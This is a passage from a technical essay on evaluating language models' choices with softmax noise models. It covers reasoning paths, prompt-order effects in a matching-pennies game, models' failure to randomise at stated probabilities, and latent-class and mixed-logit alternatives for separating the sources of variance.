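At beta = 0, every answer has a probability of one half, so the log-likelihood is −0.693 per answer. Giving each question its own answer probabilities raises this to −0.056, which makes each answer about 1.9 times as probable on average and 100 answers together more than 10^27 times as probable. Two runs of the model on the same question give the same answer 98% of the time, compared with half the time if answers were chosen by coin toss.

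A milder version of this error is easier to miss. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and 1% of the time on the remaining tenth. Its overall accuracy is 89.2%, which gives a beta of 2.11 and suggests a model that is usually right and makes occasional errors. With that beta for every question, a majority vote among 11 runs would be right 99.95% of the time. The vote would actually be right only 90% of the time, because nearly every run is wrong on the remaining tenth of the questions and voting doesn't correct an error that most runs make.

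The evaluator has interpreted systematic mistakes as noise. Real models make such mistakes, as Phi-4-reasoning did on the competition problem it missed in all 160 runs.

Letting the values vary from question to question leads to the opposite error. The fit becomes perfect, with a gap of 4.6 that favours the right answer on half of the questions and the wrong answer on the rest. No one would conclude that the model values the wrong answer to a question of fact, but that conclusion would seem natural for a choice between gambles or policies, where it could be just as mistaken if the model had made a reasoning error.

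Estimates of ability have a similar problem. The Rasch model gives every question its own difficulty, which is enough to describe the single model above. But a second model might be right 99% of the time on the questions where the first is right 1% of the time, and 1% of the time where the first is right 99% of the time. All the questions then have the same average success rate, and so do both models. The best Rasch fit therefore assigns equal difficulties and equal abilities, and predicts that each model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly.

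Pooling different versions of one prompt can produce the same result. In a version of Foster's game with symmetric prizes, Gemma 4 with reasoning on chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies in one of the two roles. Each action came first in half of the prompts, so the pooled share of each was 50%. Zero is a reasonable estimate of the value gap, since the payoffs give no reason to prefer either action. But the replies were not random, because the list order predicted every one.

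Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that wording can matter as much as order. In one of their games, a player receives a number, claims to have that number or a higher one, and may be challenged. When they replaced the bluffing story with a formal description of the same payoffs, GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate on low numbers rose from 8% to 67%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed at 59%. If fixed values and one beta described GPT-4o-mini's answers, its rate should not have changed. The new description also made the range of allowed claims more prominent, which may explain some of the increase.

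A fixed noise scale can mislead even when there is only one route. Helzner cites two warnings from economics. Wilcox argued that beta is comparable across contexts only if the values are on a common scale in each one. Apesteguia and Ballester showed that, with fixed noise, a more risk-averse chooser can appear less risk averse. Suppose the options are a certain $50 and an even chance of $20 or $100, and beta is 10. In a standard formula, the utility of x dollars is x^(1−r) / (1−r), or ln x when r is 1, and a higher r means more risk aversion. The share of the safe option is then:

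| Risk aversion r | Share of the safe option |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 50% |

At high r the utilities are tiny, so multiplying their difference by 10 still leaves it close to zero. A share of 60% therefore fits two very different levels of risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster avoided this by choosing a value formula in which the gap between two portfolios changes steadily with risk aversion.

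### What one beta can do

The single-noise-scale likelihood is exact for one-token answers to a fixed prompt. Buchanan and Foster also got good fits across hundreds of prompts with one value formula and one scale per model, but none of the models they tested reasoned before answering. For open models, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variance in the score gaps between portfolios. For closed models, where only the choices were visible, the pseudo-R² (0 for no improvement on a baseline, 1 for perfect prediction) was between 0.43 and 0.89.

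A single beta also takes fewer runs to estimate than separate probabilities for each question, which require many runs per question. With only one run per question, an evaluator could not tell the 99%-and-1% model from a coin toss without knowing something else about the questions.

Variation between reasoning paths can even produce a curve close to a softmax. If a chain of thought adds up many small considerations, each of which may or may not come up in a given run, the final log-odds will have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. If the centre of that distribution moves in proportion to the gap in value, the share of each answer will follow an S-shaped curve that is hard to distinguish from the Boltzmann one. In the three-route example, the log-odds instead fall into two clusters, at 3.89 and −3.89, and may not move with the values. How well one beta works therefore depends on how the paths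 vary, which may differ between tasks.

Several studies have fitted softmax models to language models' choices on narrow tasks. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), a model had to infer which of two boxes a ball came from, given its colour. Its choices followed a softmax curve, with a beta of 13.25 at a sampling temperature of 0.5 and 8.93 at 1. This supports the single-beta model, but beta tracked sampling temperature less closely than it does in one-token answers. Doubling the temperature reduced beta by only a third instead of halving it.

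*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a harder inference task. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. The paper models the final choice as a softmax over the accumulated evidence. The softmax has a sharpness parameter, which works like beta, and the model also has terms for imperfect memory and favourite buttons. In all 38 fits, which covered language models, people and an optimal player, this model predicted new choices better than a baseline built from each player's overall choice frequencies. Extended reasoning usually raised the sharpness. Across language models, sharpness alone accounted for 63% of the variance in the accuracy they lost at the final choice. The baseline is easy to beat, but the result shows that a softmax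 can usefully summarise reasoning models' choices when all the questions have the same form and the values are known exactly.

Yamin and colleagues measured fit by how often a model's decision was the cheapest one, given its stated probability of illness and its fitted costs. They also added a probability to the prompt, either the model's own or the correct one, and refitted the costs:

| Model | Patient's data only | Model's own probability added | Correct probability added |
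|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

These percentages don't test the noise formula, since they compare each decision only with the best option. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, which a low cost of deferral easily matches. But the costs clearly capture something, because they matched decisions much better than the costs the models reported when asked.

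The fitted costs changed with the prompt. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much a correct probability would improve each model's decisions, assuming that its costs stayed fixed. These predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.75 when they used costs refitted to the new decisions. The reason may be that a number in the prompt leads the model to calculate expected costs, which it seldom does otherwise. Their method can't confirm this because it uses only the decisions.

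Pechon-Elkins and Chun, however, found that a fixed bluff rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as any of their softmax models, and they decline to interpret beta as a measure of rationality. Their estimates of beta also used payoffs from an earlier description of the game, so the assumed values were partly wrong.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted a softmax over expected utility to choices between a gamble and a sure amount. The pseudo-R² was 0.767 in one data set but 0.004 in another, barely better than a coin toss, although the formula favoured the chosen option 72% of the time in the second. This can happen when beta is close to zero, because the formula then puts every probability near 50%, even for the choices it predicts correctly. One possible cause of such a small beta is firm choices against the assumed values, as in the example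 with 99% and 1% questions.

Using one beta is harmless when the evaluator only needs to reproduce answer frequencies for a fixed set of prompts and options, since a softmax with suitable values can match any such frequencies. The error is also small when nearly all paths lead to the same answer. Comparing two conditions of one experiment is fairly safe if the questions and the scale of the values stay the same, and Helzner limits the interpretation of beta to such comparisons. The risk is greater when the evaluator applies the fitted values to new stakes, options or questions.

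One check that takes little compute is to run every question twice. If the two answers agree much more often than the fitted formula predicts, the formula needs different probabilities for different questions. Like any count of answers to one prompt, this check cannot detect whether the answers to a single question come from several reasoning paths.

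## Reasoning models choosing in games and with stated probabilities

In Foster's game experiment, every model answered each prompt 10 or 40 times, which is enough to check whether runs on one prompt agree more often than a softmax predicts. The design also separates variation among replies to the same prompt from differences between versions of the prompt, two things that look the same in pooled data.

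### The game and its equilibrium

The economists Goeree and Holt had earlier used the game with human subjects. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row earns more when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column earns more when they don't. With a base prize of u, the prizes are as follows, Row's first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
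| Row plays Top | k × u, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

The multiplier k is 2, 4 or 8 and changes only one of Row's prizes.

An opponent can exploit a predictable player, so in equilibrium both players randomise, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between their two options. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects p × u + (1 − p) × 2u from Left and p × 2u + (1 − p) × u from Right. These are equal at p = 1/2, whatever k is. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects q × k × u + (1 − q) × u from Top and q × u + (1 − q) × 2u from Bottom, which are equal at q = 1/k. Raising Row's prize should therefore make Column play Left less often without changing how often Row plays Top.

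A Boltzmann chooser would respond to its own prize instead. If Row expects Column to play each action half the time, Top is worth (k + 1) × u / 2 and Bottom is worth 1.5u. Top's advantage is then zero at k = 2, u at k = 4 and 3u at k = 8.

Foster tested three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) with reasoning off and on, and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) with reasoning on. Foster collected 40 replies from the open models and 10 from the commercial ones for each of the 12 versions of a prompt, which differed in letters and listing order. The prompt did not mention equilibrium and included no instruction to randomise.

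### Spread within prompts and between them

With reasoning on, all six models responded to their own prize when playing as Row. At k = 8, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, similar to the human subjects' 96%.

A softmax closely fits Gemma 4's pooled choices as Row. With payoffs in multiples of the base prize and a beta of 5, it predicts shares of 50%, 99.3% and almost 100% for Top at the three values of k. The observed shares are 50.0%, 99.8% and 99.7%. But at k = 2 the softmax also predicts an even split on every prompt, whereas Gemma 4 always chose the first-listed action. The other five models did so in at least 96% of their replies.

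At k = 4 and k = 8, Gemma 4's answers hardly varied. It chose Top in all 40 replies for 65 of the 72 prompt versions.

To see how much of a pooled spread comes from within prompts, we can compare how often two replies to the same prompt disagree with how often any two replies from the pool disagree. The same ratio earlier gave the within-path share of the variance. From Foster's agreement rates and pooled shares, with reasoning on:

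| Model and role | k | Pooled share | Same prompt: replies disagree | Whole pool: replies disagree | Spread within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, Row | 2 | 50.0% Top | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Nemotron, Column | 4 | 47.4% Left | 11% | 50% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8, Column | 2 | 49.3% Left | 42% | 50% | 84% |
| Gemini, Row | 4 | 63.9% Top | 43% | 46% | 93% |
| Haiku, Column | 4 | 19.4% Left | 31% | 31% | nearly all |
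| Gemma 4, Column | 4 | 16.2% Left | 27% | 27% | nearly all |

The first three rows have almost the same pooled share, but all of the spread in the first comes from the prompts, while most of the spread in the third comes from differences between runs. Nemotron's spread as Column also came mostly from the prompts, because it chose the first-listed action 95.5% of the time. With reasoning off, its pooled share was similar (55.1%), but about 89% of the spread was within prompts. Reasoning made each prompt's answer more predictable without making the pooled answers less evenly split.

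A mixture over prompts differs from both noise in the values and variation between reasoning paths. A fitted beta would misrepresent it whether the evaluator pooled the replies or used only one version of the prompt. On the pooled replies at k = 2, Gemma 4 appears indifferent between Top and Bottom, with noise deciding each choice. On one version of the prompt, it appears to have an infinitely strong preference for Top, although its choice depended only on which action came first.

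Any beta for a game also depends on what the evaluator assumes the model believes about its opponent. If Row expected Column to play the equilibrium mix, Top and Bottom would have equal value at every k, and no beta could produce a 99.8% share for Top. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also had to make such assumptions. For example, they assumed that a model initially expects its opponent to cooperate half the time. They call these numbers design choices.

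Wording also affects answers outside games. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had four models, all without reasoning, answer factual and mathematical questions in several equivalent wordings, with five runs of each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on one test, they differed 17.2% of the time across wordings and 6.6% within one wording, so only about 38% of the pooled spread came from differences between runs.

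### Where different arguments lead to different choices

Gemma 4 and Haiku did vary on a fixed prompt when they played Column. Their reasoning suggests that they were not randomising, although their shares of Left were not far from the equilibrium values of 25% and 12.5%. Foster read ten of Gemma 4's replies as Column and 20 of Haiku's, half of them ending in Left and half in Right. In every reply that ended in Left, the model broke a tie by the players' joint earnings, which are highest if Row wins the large prize. In every reply that ended in Right, the model cited Right's larger weight in the equilibrium mix as a reason to choose it, but a 75% weight means choosing Right only 75% of the time.

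Gemini's replies as Row show a similar pattern. In eight of the ten that Foster read, Gemini chose Top, reasoning that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. In the other two, it chose Bottom, predicting that Column would anticipate a choice of Top.

This looks like a mixture over routes, each with its own nearly certain answer. It is the experiment's best evidence for the path account, but Foster developed the categories after reading the replies, and the sample is small. The model may also have favoured an action before writing a reason for it. A softmax could produce the same shares, so the case for routes depends on the text of the reasoning. One could test the path account by stopping a trace just before the argument appears and having the model finish it many times.

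The temperature experiments can't help here, because Foster varied temperature only with reasoning off. Higher temperatures made the choices on each prompt more mixed, as expected of one-token answers. For Qwen3.8, the average share of the less common action on a prompt rose from 9.3% at T = 0.25 to 31.4% at T = 1.25. For Gemma 4, it rose only from 1.5% at T = 0.25 to 6.9% at T = 1.5. The change is hardly noticeable in Gemma 4's pooled shares, where Left as Column at k = 8 went from 28.1% to 31.7%.

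### Choosing with a stated probability

A model could fail to mix in the game because it never decides to. Foster therefore also gave the models a task with no opponent and no prizes, in which the prompt tells them to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. The probability took nine values from 1% to 99%. Leaving out 50%, a model that followed the instruction exactly would choose the less likely letter in 17.3% of replies. The actual shares were:

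| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, with a random-number tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.8 | 14.7% | 0% | 17.4% |
| Nemotron | 37.8% | 1.2% | 17.4% |
| Haiku | – | 0% | 18.6% |
| Luna | – | 0.6% | 18.5% |
| Gemini | – | 0% | 17.5% |

Qwen3.8's 14.7% is close to the target, and reasoning reduced it to nothing. (Nemotron's 37.8% has a different cause. With reasoning off, it favoured whichever letter the instruction named first, even at a stated probability of 1%.)

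If the value of each letter is the logarithm of its stated probability, a Boltzmann chooser with a beta of 1 follows the instruction perfectly. For the four models that never chose the less likely letter, the estimated beta is infinite. These models are not doing what the prompt asks, even though an infinite beta would normally suggest perfect rationality. The path account also fits their choices if every path leads to the more likely letter, so results with no spread cannot distinguish the two accounts.

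Yang and Zhang (2025) found the same behaviour in *Failure to Mix*, where they asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 runs. All eight models switched almost completely from one answer to the other when the requested probability crossed 50%. Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the highest setting, had essentially no effect. If temperature acted on the whole answer as it does on a single token, raising it from 1 to 2 would have increased the share of "1" answers from 2% to 12.5%.

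The models often calculated the right mix of answers. In one of Yang and Zhang's problems, a DNA fragment matches genes A and B equally well, and earlier fragments came from A 1,000 times and from B 1,500 times. All five models tested concluded that they should answer A 40% of the time, but they almost never answered A.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured this gap, mostly with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. When GPT-4o described a distribution in a single reply, the distance from the target was 0.03. When it gave one draw per request, the distance was 0.52, and telling it to reason step by step only reduced this to 0.43. (*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large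 Language Models* (2024) had already noted the same gap for coin flips and survey answers.)

Yang and Zhang suspect that reinforcement learning on questions with one right answer causes the problem. Results from Jang and colleagues suggest that it is only part of the cause. They tested OLMo 2, an open model with a published version from each stage of training. The distance rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after training on example answers, to 0.41 after training on preferences, and to 0.44 after this kind of reinforcement learning, which was the smallest of the three increases.

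### Reasoning about randomness without a random number

In all 48 replies that Foster read from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku in his game, the model worked on the equilibrium mix, usually correctly, but then argued for one action instead of using the mix. In one trace, Gemma 4 compared equilibrium play to a coin flip but chose Top because it had to name a single action.

In the task with stated probabilities, a keyword search found descriptions of an imaginary draw in the traces of 64.5% of Gemma 4's replies and 82.2% of Nemotron's. Yet Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter.

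Imaginary draws may fail because the numbers in them are predictable. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. Suppose a model imagines a number and chooses the named letter if the number is no higher than the stated percentage. Any number from 34 to 66 then leads to the likelier letter at all eight of Foster's unequal probabilities. The traces could differ greatly, even in the numbers they contain, and still all lead to the same answer at a given probability.

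Giving the model a real random number largely fixed the problem. Foster's tool returned a number between 0 and 1, and the model decided how to use it. At unequal probabilities, Gemma 4 followed the obvious rule in all but 31 of 3,840 decisions, choosing the named letter if the number was below the stated probability. Once the number is in the text, the answer is practically certain, so nearly all the variation in answers is between reasoning paths. The frequencies match those of a softmax with a beta of 1, but two answers drawn after the same number would almost always agree.

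In the game, some models rarely used the tool. Gemma 4 requested a number in 98% of decisions at k = 2 but in only 7% at k = 4 and k = 8, so as Row it still chose Top in at least 96% of its replies at the two higher values. Haiku used the tool nearly every time, and its choices were about as close to equilibrium as exact randomisation would produce in a sample of that size.

### Conflicting results

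Foster concludes that no tested model reliably implements stated probabilities without a tool. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, got around this by telling models to write a random string first and then calculate the answer from it. For a 30–70 choice, they measured the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, on a scale where always giving the more likely answer scores about 117. The string reduced DeepSeek-R1's score from 70 to 1.5 and QwQ-32B's from 110 to 2.5. A random-number generator scored 1.9 with the same number of draws.

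The models often added up the character codes of the string and took the remainder after division by the number of options. The bias shrinks quickly as the string gets longer. Suppose each character's code is even with probability 70%, independently of the others. The sum of n codes is then even with probability (1 + 0.4^n) / 2, which is 70% for one character but only 50.5% for five. The randomness comes from ordinary token sampling, and the calculation passes it on to the answer.

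The two findings are compatible because Foster's prompts did not suggest this method and the models did not come up with it often enough to matter. The failure to mix therefore reflects how models reason under ordinary prompts, not a limit on what sampled reasoning can produce.

The studies also conflict on whether reasoning makes models more deterministic. In Foster's data, it did so for Qwen3.8 and Nemotron. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the opposite for Qwen3, which gave only 42 when asked to pick a number from 1 to 100 with its reasoning off. The tasks differ, however. When 100 numbers are equally likely, the model has no obvious answer to reason toward. Gu and colleagues agree with Foster about outside randomness, since all but the smallest Qwen3 models could turn a supplied random number into a fair draw from ten digits.

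*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) calls sampling a "surprising strength" of language models and reports that their samples are sometimes closer to the target than a true random sampler's. Independent draws could not do this consistently, so unless it was luck, the models were adjusting later draws to earlier ones. That fits *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), in which 10 of 11 models failed every test when each draw was a separate request but passed some when they made all the draws in one reply. It also fits another of Foster's experiments, in which models saw their own earlier choices. When told to choose each letter half the time, Gemma 4 chose each exactly five times in all 48 sequences of ten, whereas independent draws would do so in about 12.

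Results in games are less uniform than those with stated probabilities. In Yang and Zhang's version of asymmetric matching pennies, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 switched sharply from one action to the other, while three other models showed more complicated patterns. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of strategic games, the strongest models nearly always gave the more common action where the equilibrium strategy is mixed. Yet 99% of the time, one of them, GPT-6 Astra, chose an action that loses nothing against an equilibrium opponent. These results are consistent because every action in the mix earns the same against such an opponent, so a score of this kind cannot detect a failure to mix.

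Training can reduce the failure. In *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), a small Qwen model initially gave heads a probability of 67.8% for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. After training that rewarded outcomes the model produced too rarely, it gave heads a probability of 4.1%.

Researchers who simulate survey respondents sometimes deliberately increase the spread of a model's answers. Jang and colleagues varied the wording and the order of the options between calls, which brought the pooled answers 21% closer to those of real respondents. The pooled answers are a useful mixture over prompts, but their spread is weak evidence of how undecided the model is on any one prompt.

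### What two-option choices with hidden traces leave open

A model can reason differently from one sample to the next and still give the same answer every time. Foster read six replies that Gemma 4 gave when playing as Row at the higher prizes, and the model chose Top in all six. In three of them, it chose Top because it judged that Column was likely enough to play Left. In the other three, it argued that Top and Bottom have the same worst outcome but Top has a better best outcome. An outside researcher who saw only the answers could not know that the model had reached Top in two different ways.

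For the commercial models, researchers can see only the company's summary of the reasoning. The word "equilibrium" appears in 22% of Luna's replies in the game, compared with at least 99% for each of the open models. Luna may reason differently, or its summaries may leave out the equilibrium.

Because the experiment has only two options, it also can't show whether adding a third would change the odds between the first two, the point on which the softmax and path accounts differ most clearly. One could test this by adding an action that only one of the arguments supports, such as one with high joint earnings but little weight in equilibrium. On the path account, the new action should take replies mainly from Left, whereas under a softmax with fixed values it would take them from Left and Right in proportion to their shares.

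## Statistical models with more than one source of noise

A single fitted beta distribution combines variation between questions, wordings and reasoning paths. Richer models can separate these sources, but each needs data that a simple tally of answers does not contain.

### A distribution or a beta for each question

The simplest replacement drops values altogether and gives every question its own answer probabilities. If n_qa runs on question q end in answer a, the likelihood is

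L = Π_q Π_a m_q(a)^n_qa

The likelihood peaks where each m_q(a) equals the observed share. Fitting the model requires only repeated runs of each question. For the three-route example, the model correctly gives 59.6% for 12 and 40.4% for 18, but it predicts nothing about other stakes, options or questions.

An evaluator who knows the values can keep the softmax and let beta vary by question:

L = Π_q Π_r [ exp(beta_q × U(a_qr)) / Σ_b exp(beta_q × U(b)) ]

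where a_qr is the answer in run r. Suppose a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If 12 is right, beta for the example is 0.389, and if 18 is right, it is −0.389. The model has to allow negative betas, because otherwise it can't describe a question that usually gets a wrong answer. But a negative beta no longer makes sense as a degree of rationality.

With few runs per question, separate estimates for each question are noisy. The usual remedy is to assume that the questions' parameters come from a common distribution and estimate its mean and spread. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, show what happens without this step. They had seven open models judge whether each of 250 candidate answers matched a reference answer, ten times under each of three prompts. On the data set with equal numbers of right and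 wrong candidates, ten judgements of one candidate carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

The first statistical model had one error rate for all right candidates and another for all wrong ones. Its 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong candidates missed the true value in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and data set. A statistical model that let the rates vary from candidate to candidate gave intervals that contained the true value 90% of the time on the balanced data set.

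### Latent classes and mixed logit

In both of these models, runs on the same question differ only in the final draw. A latent-class model instead assumes that each run belongs to one of K hidden classes, each with its own softmax:

m(a) = Σ_k π_k × exp(V_k(a)) / Σ_b exp(V_k(b))

π_k is the share of runs in class k, and V_k(a) is the value of answer a in that class, multiplied by beta. The likelihood is the product of m(a) over all runs. The three-route example needs only two classes. In one class, with 60% of the runs, answer 12 has the highest value by a margin of 3.89. In the other, answer 18 has the highest value by the same margin.

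Mixed logit replaces the list of classes with any distribution G over the values, so the sum becomes an integral:

m(a) = ∫ [ exp(V(a)) / Σ_b exp(V(b)) ] dG(V)

In a random utility model, a chooser always takes the option with the highest value, but the values vary randomly. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that for any such model, some mixed logit matches its choice probabilities as closely as we like on every list of options up to a given length, provided that the values are bounded and change continuously with the features of the options, and that ties have probability zero.

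They also point out that the theorem doesn't specify which distribution G to use, and that the data may not be enough to determine it. The first limit matters here because many applications assume a bell-shaped G, which does not fit the two clusters in the three-route example.

### Recovering classes that nobody can see

Answer counts on one prompt can't be used to identify the classes, for the same reason that they can't separate routes from noisy values. If two classes have weights π and 1 − π and give an answer with probabilities p_1 and p_2, the likelihood depends only on π × p_1 + (1 − π) × p_2, as Kaptein and Ketelaar (2018) point out in *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models*. For example, a 60–40 mixture of classes with probabilities of 98% and 2% gives the answer 59.6% of the time, and so does an even mixture of classes with probabilities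 of 90% and 29.2%.

One way out is to collect several answers from the same class. Studies of consumers can do this by following one person through several purchases. With a reasoning model, the evaluator can stop a path partway and sample several continuations. The likelihood is then

L = Π_g Σ_k π_k Π_j P_k(a_gj)

where g is a stopped path, j numbers its continuations, and P_k(a) is the probability of answer a in class k. As with finished paths, three answers from each are enough for two classes, provided that the path has already settled into its class when it stops.

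Another way is to vary the stakes. Kaptein and Ketelaar cite a theorem by Follmann and Lambert that, for classes that respond equally to the stakes, q different levels are enough to identify up to √(q + 2) − 1 classes. Two classes therefore take seven levels, and three take 14. Suppose again that 12 and 18 are labels for gambles, and that every route takes a bonus on 18 fully into account. A negative bonus is a penalty. The share of 12 is then:

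| Bonus added to 18 | One softmax, gap of 0.389 | Two classes | Bell-shaped mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 98.8% | 81.1% | 81% |
| −2 | 91.6% | 65.1% | 70% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 52.2% | 42% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 28.4% | 28% |

The last column shows a bell-shaped distribution of gaps, chosen to match the two-class shares at −4 and 4. It does not reproduce the plateau in the middle, where a bonus barely changes the share.

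*Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) proves that answers to different lists of options also identify a mixture of two softmaxes, except for a negligible set of parameter values. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) describes an exception, in which two different populations give the same results in every comparison of two or three options. In one population, half rank four options a, b, c, d and half rank them b, a, d, c. In the other, half rank them b, a, c, d and half rank them a, b, d, c.

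New wordings give more conditions in the same way. But any of these changes may also affect how often the model takes each route. The methods above assume that the class shares stay fixed or that the evaluator has modelled how they change.

### Using the reasoning traces

If the traces are visible, the evaluator can assign each one to a route. The likelihood no longer contains a sum over hidden classes:

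L = Π_r π_k(r) × p_k(r)(a_r)

where k(r) is the route of run r, and p_k(a) is the chance that route k ends in answer a. The best estimates are simple counts, namely the share of traces on each route and the share of each answer within it.

Suppose 40 of 100 traces take route 1, and of those, 39 end in 18 and one ends in 12. The estimated share of the route is 40%, give or take ten points. The estimated chance that a trace on this route ends in 12 is 2.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 13%, so the log-odds in favour of 18 are between about 1.9 and 5.4. This range is wide, but it rules out nearly even odds between the two answers on this route. The same 100 answers without their traces could not rule that out.

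The traces also distinguish routes 2 and 3, which a latent-class model of the answers would merge. The distinction matters if someone adds the answer 15, because only route 3 leads to it.

### How much comes from questions, wording and repeat runs

Recent studies of model evaluations have measured some of these sources of spread, though none of them grouped traces into routes.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reasoning strategies on one small model, and twelve models with one simple prompt. It used six tasks, from arithmetic puzzles to sonnets, with 30 runs per configuration. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the wording of benchmark questions without changing the right answer, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typos or extra punctuation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and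 Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) fitted a statistical model with separate terms for questions, prompts, language models, temperatures and repeats. One application used 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with four prompts, three language models, three temperatures and eight repeats.

| Study | What it divides up | Question | Wording | Repeat run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
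| ReasonBENCH | Individual scores | Part of the 73–75% explained | Not varied | 0.6–1.2%, with another 25–27% unexplained |
| Brittlebench | Individual right or wrong answers | The remainder | About half for most open models, over 25% for commercial ones | Included under wording |
| Messing, MMLU | Variance of the average score | 80% | 2.7% | At most about 0.2% |

The figures for wording measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so their figure includes run-to-run noise, and they describe it as an upper bound. Messing's figures describe the error in an average, where noise in individual answers largely cancels out. The results also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Messing excluded a fifth prompt because it didn't ask for a letter and so produced many cut-off replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised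 the share due to wording to 70%.

The small repeat effect in *ReasonBENCH* is compatible with large variation in the answers to individual questions, because it measures whether a whole run scores higher or lower than the others across a task. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 20. Those 20 questions produce all the variation within questions, which is 24% of the total variance. Differences between whole-run scores account for only about 0.2%, because lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel out within a run.

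The unexplained quarter in *ReasonBENCH* is probably largely variation between runs, since the analysis already accounts for how each system does on each question. The paper leaves the spread within individual problems to future work. A smaller test of three strategies found about as much variation between runs at temperature zero as at 0.7. The paper mentions server effects and randomness in the strategies themselves as possible causes.

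Messing notes that the model doesn't attribute any variance to reasoning traces. It goes into a general error term.

### Flexibility, labels and hidden traces

*A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) observes that mixed logit is so flexible that it is hard to identify and estimate. On a single prompt, it can fit any answer distribution, but so can a softmax with free values.

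Even the most general mixed logit cannot produce some results across several lists of options, such as 18 becoming more common when 15 is added. Versions used in practice are more restricted. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2022) proves that, for a fixed set of options, a mixed logit can approximate every random utility model only if it describes the options by enough features, typically at least n − 1 features for n options. In the paper's data on DVD sales, which had four products and two features, the standard mixed logit could not closely approximate half of the possible preference rankings.

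A better safeguard is to test predictions on a condition left out of the fit. In the bonus example, the single softmax from the original prompt predicts a 17% share for 12 at a bonus of 2, and the two-class model predicts 52%, a difference that would be easy to detect with fifty runs.

Grouping traces into routes involves judgement. Splitting one route into two leaves the answer distribution unchanged, but labelling mistakes affect the conclusions. If a labeller put 10% of the traces from each side of the example on the wrong side, route 1 would appear to end in 18 only 84% of the time instead of 98%. A labeller who can see the final answer may make the opposite error and sort the traces by answer, which makes every route seem to determine the answer.

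The evaluator can reduce both problems by fixing the categories in advance, removing every statement of the answer from the trace, and using two different labellers. Asking one language model to label each trace ten times is a poor substitute for a second labeller, because Zhang and Martinez found that repeated judgements of the same item add little information.

For closed models, the company's summary of the reasoning is at best a noisy label for the reasoning path the model took. Without the full reasoning traces, an evaluator can still vary the stakes and options and fit latent classes to the answers, but cannot check that the classes correspond to reasoning paths.

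### A sampling design

How to spend a budget of runs depends on the aim. For a fixed model and temperature, Messing's formula for the variance of an average score reduces to

Var = σ²_question / N + σ²_wording / V + σ²_interaction / (N × V) + σ²_run / (N × V × R)

with N questions, V wordings and R repeats. (The interaction term here includes other leftover error.) Repeats reduce only the last term, so new questions are usually the better purchase. On MMLU, running each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of Messing's recommended allocation for the same number of calls.

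Repeated runs help more when comparing two models on the same questions, because much of the variation in question difficulty cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that run-to-run noise in such comparisons is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test, pairing questions and averaging runs reduced the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

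To find out how a model's answers vary and what they imply about its values, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Run every question four times with the same prompt. A question with a 60–40 split will show both answers about 85% of the time.
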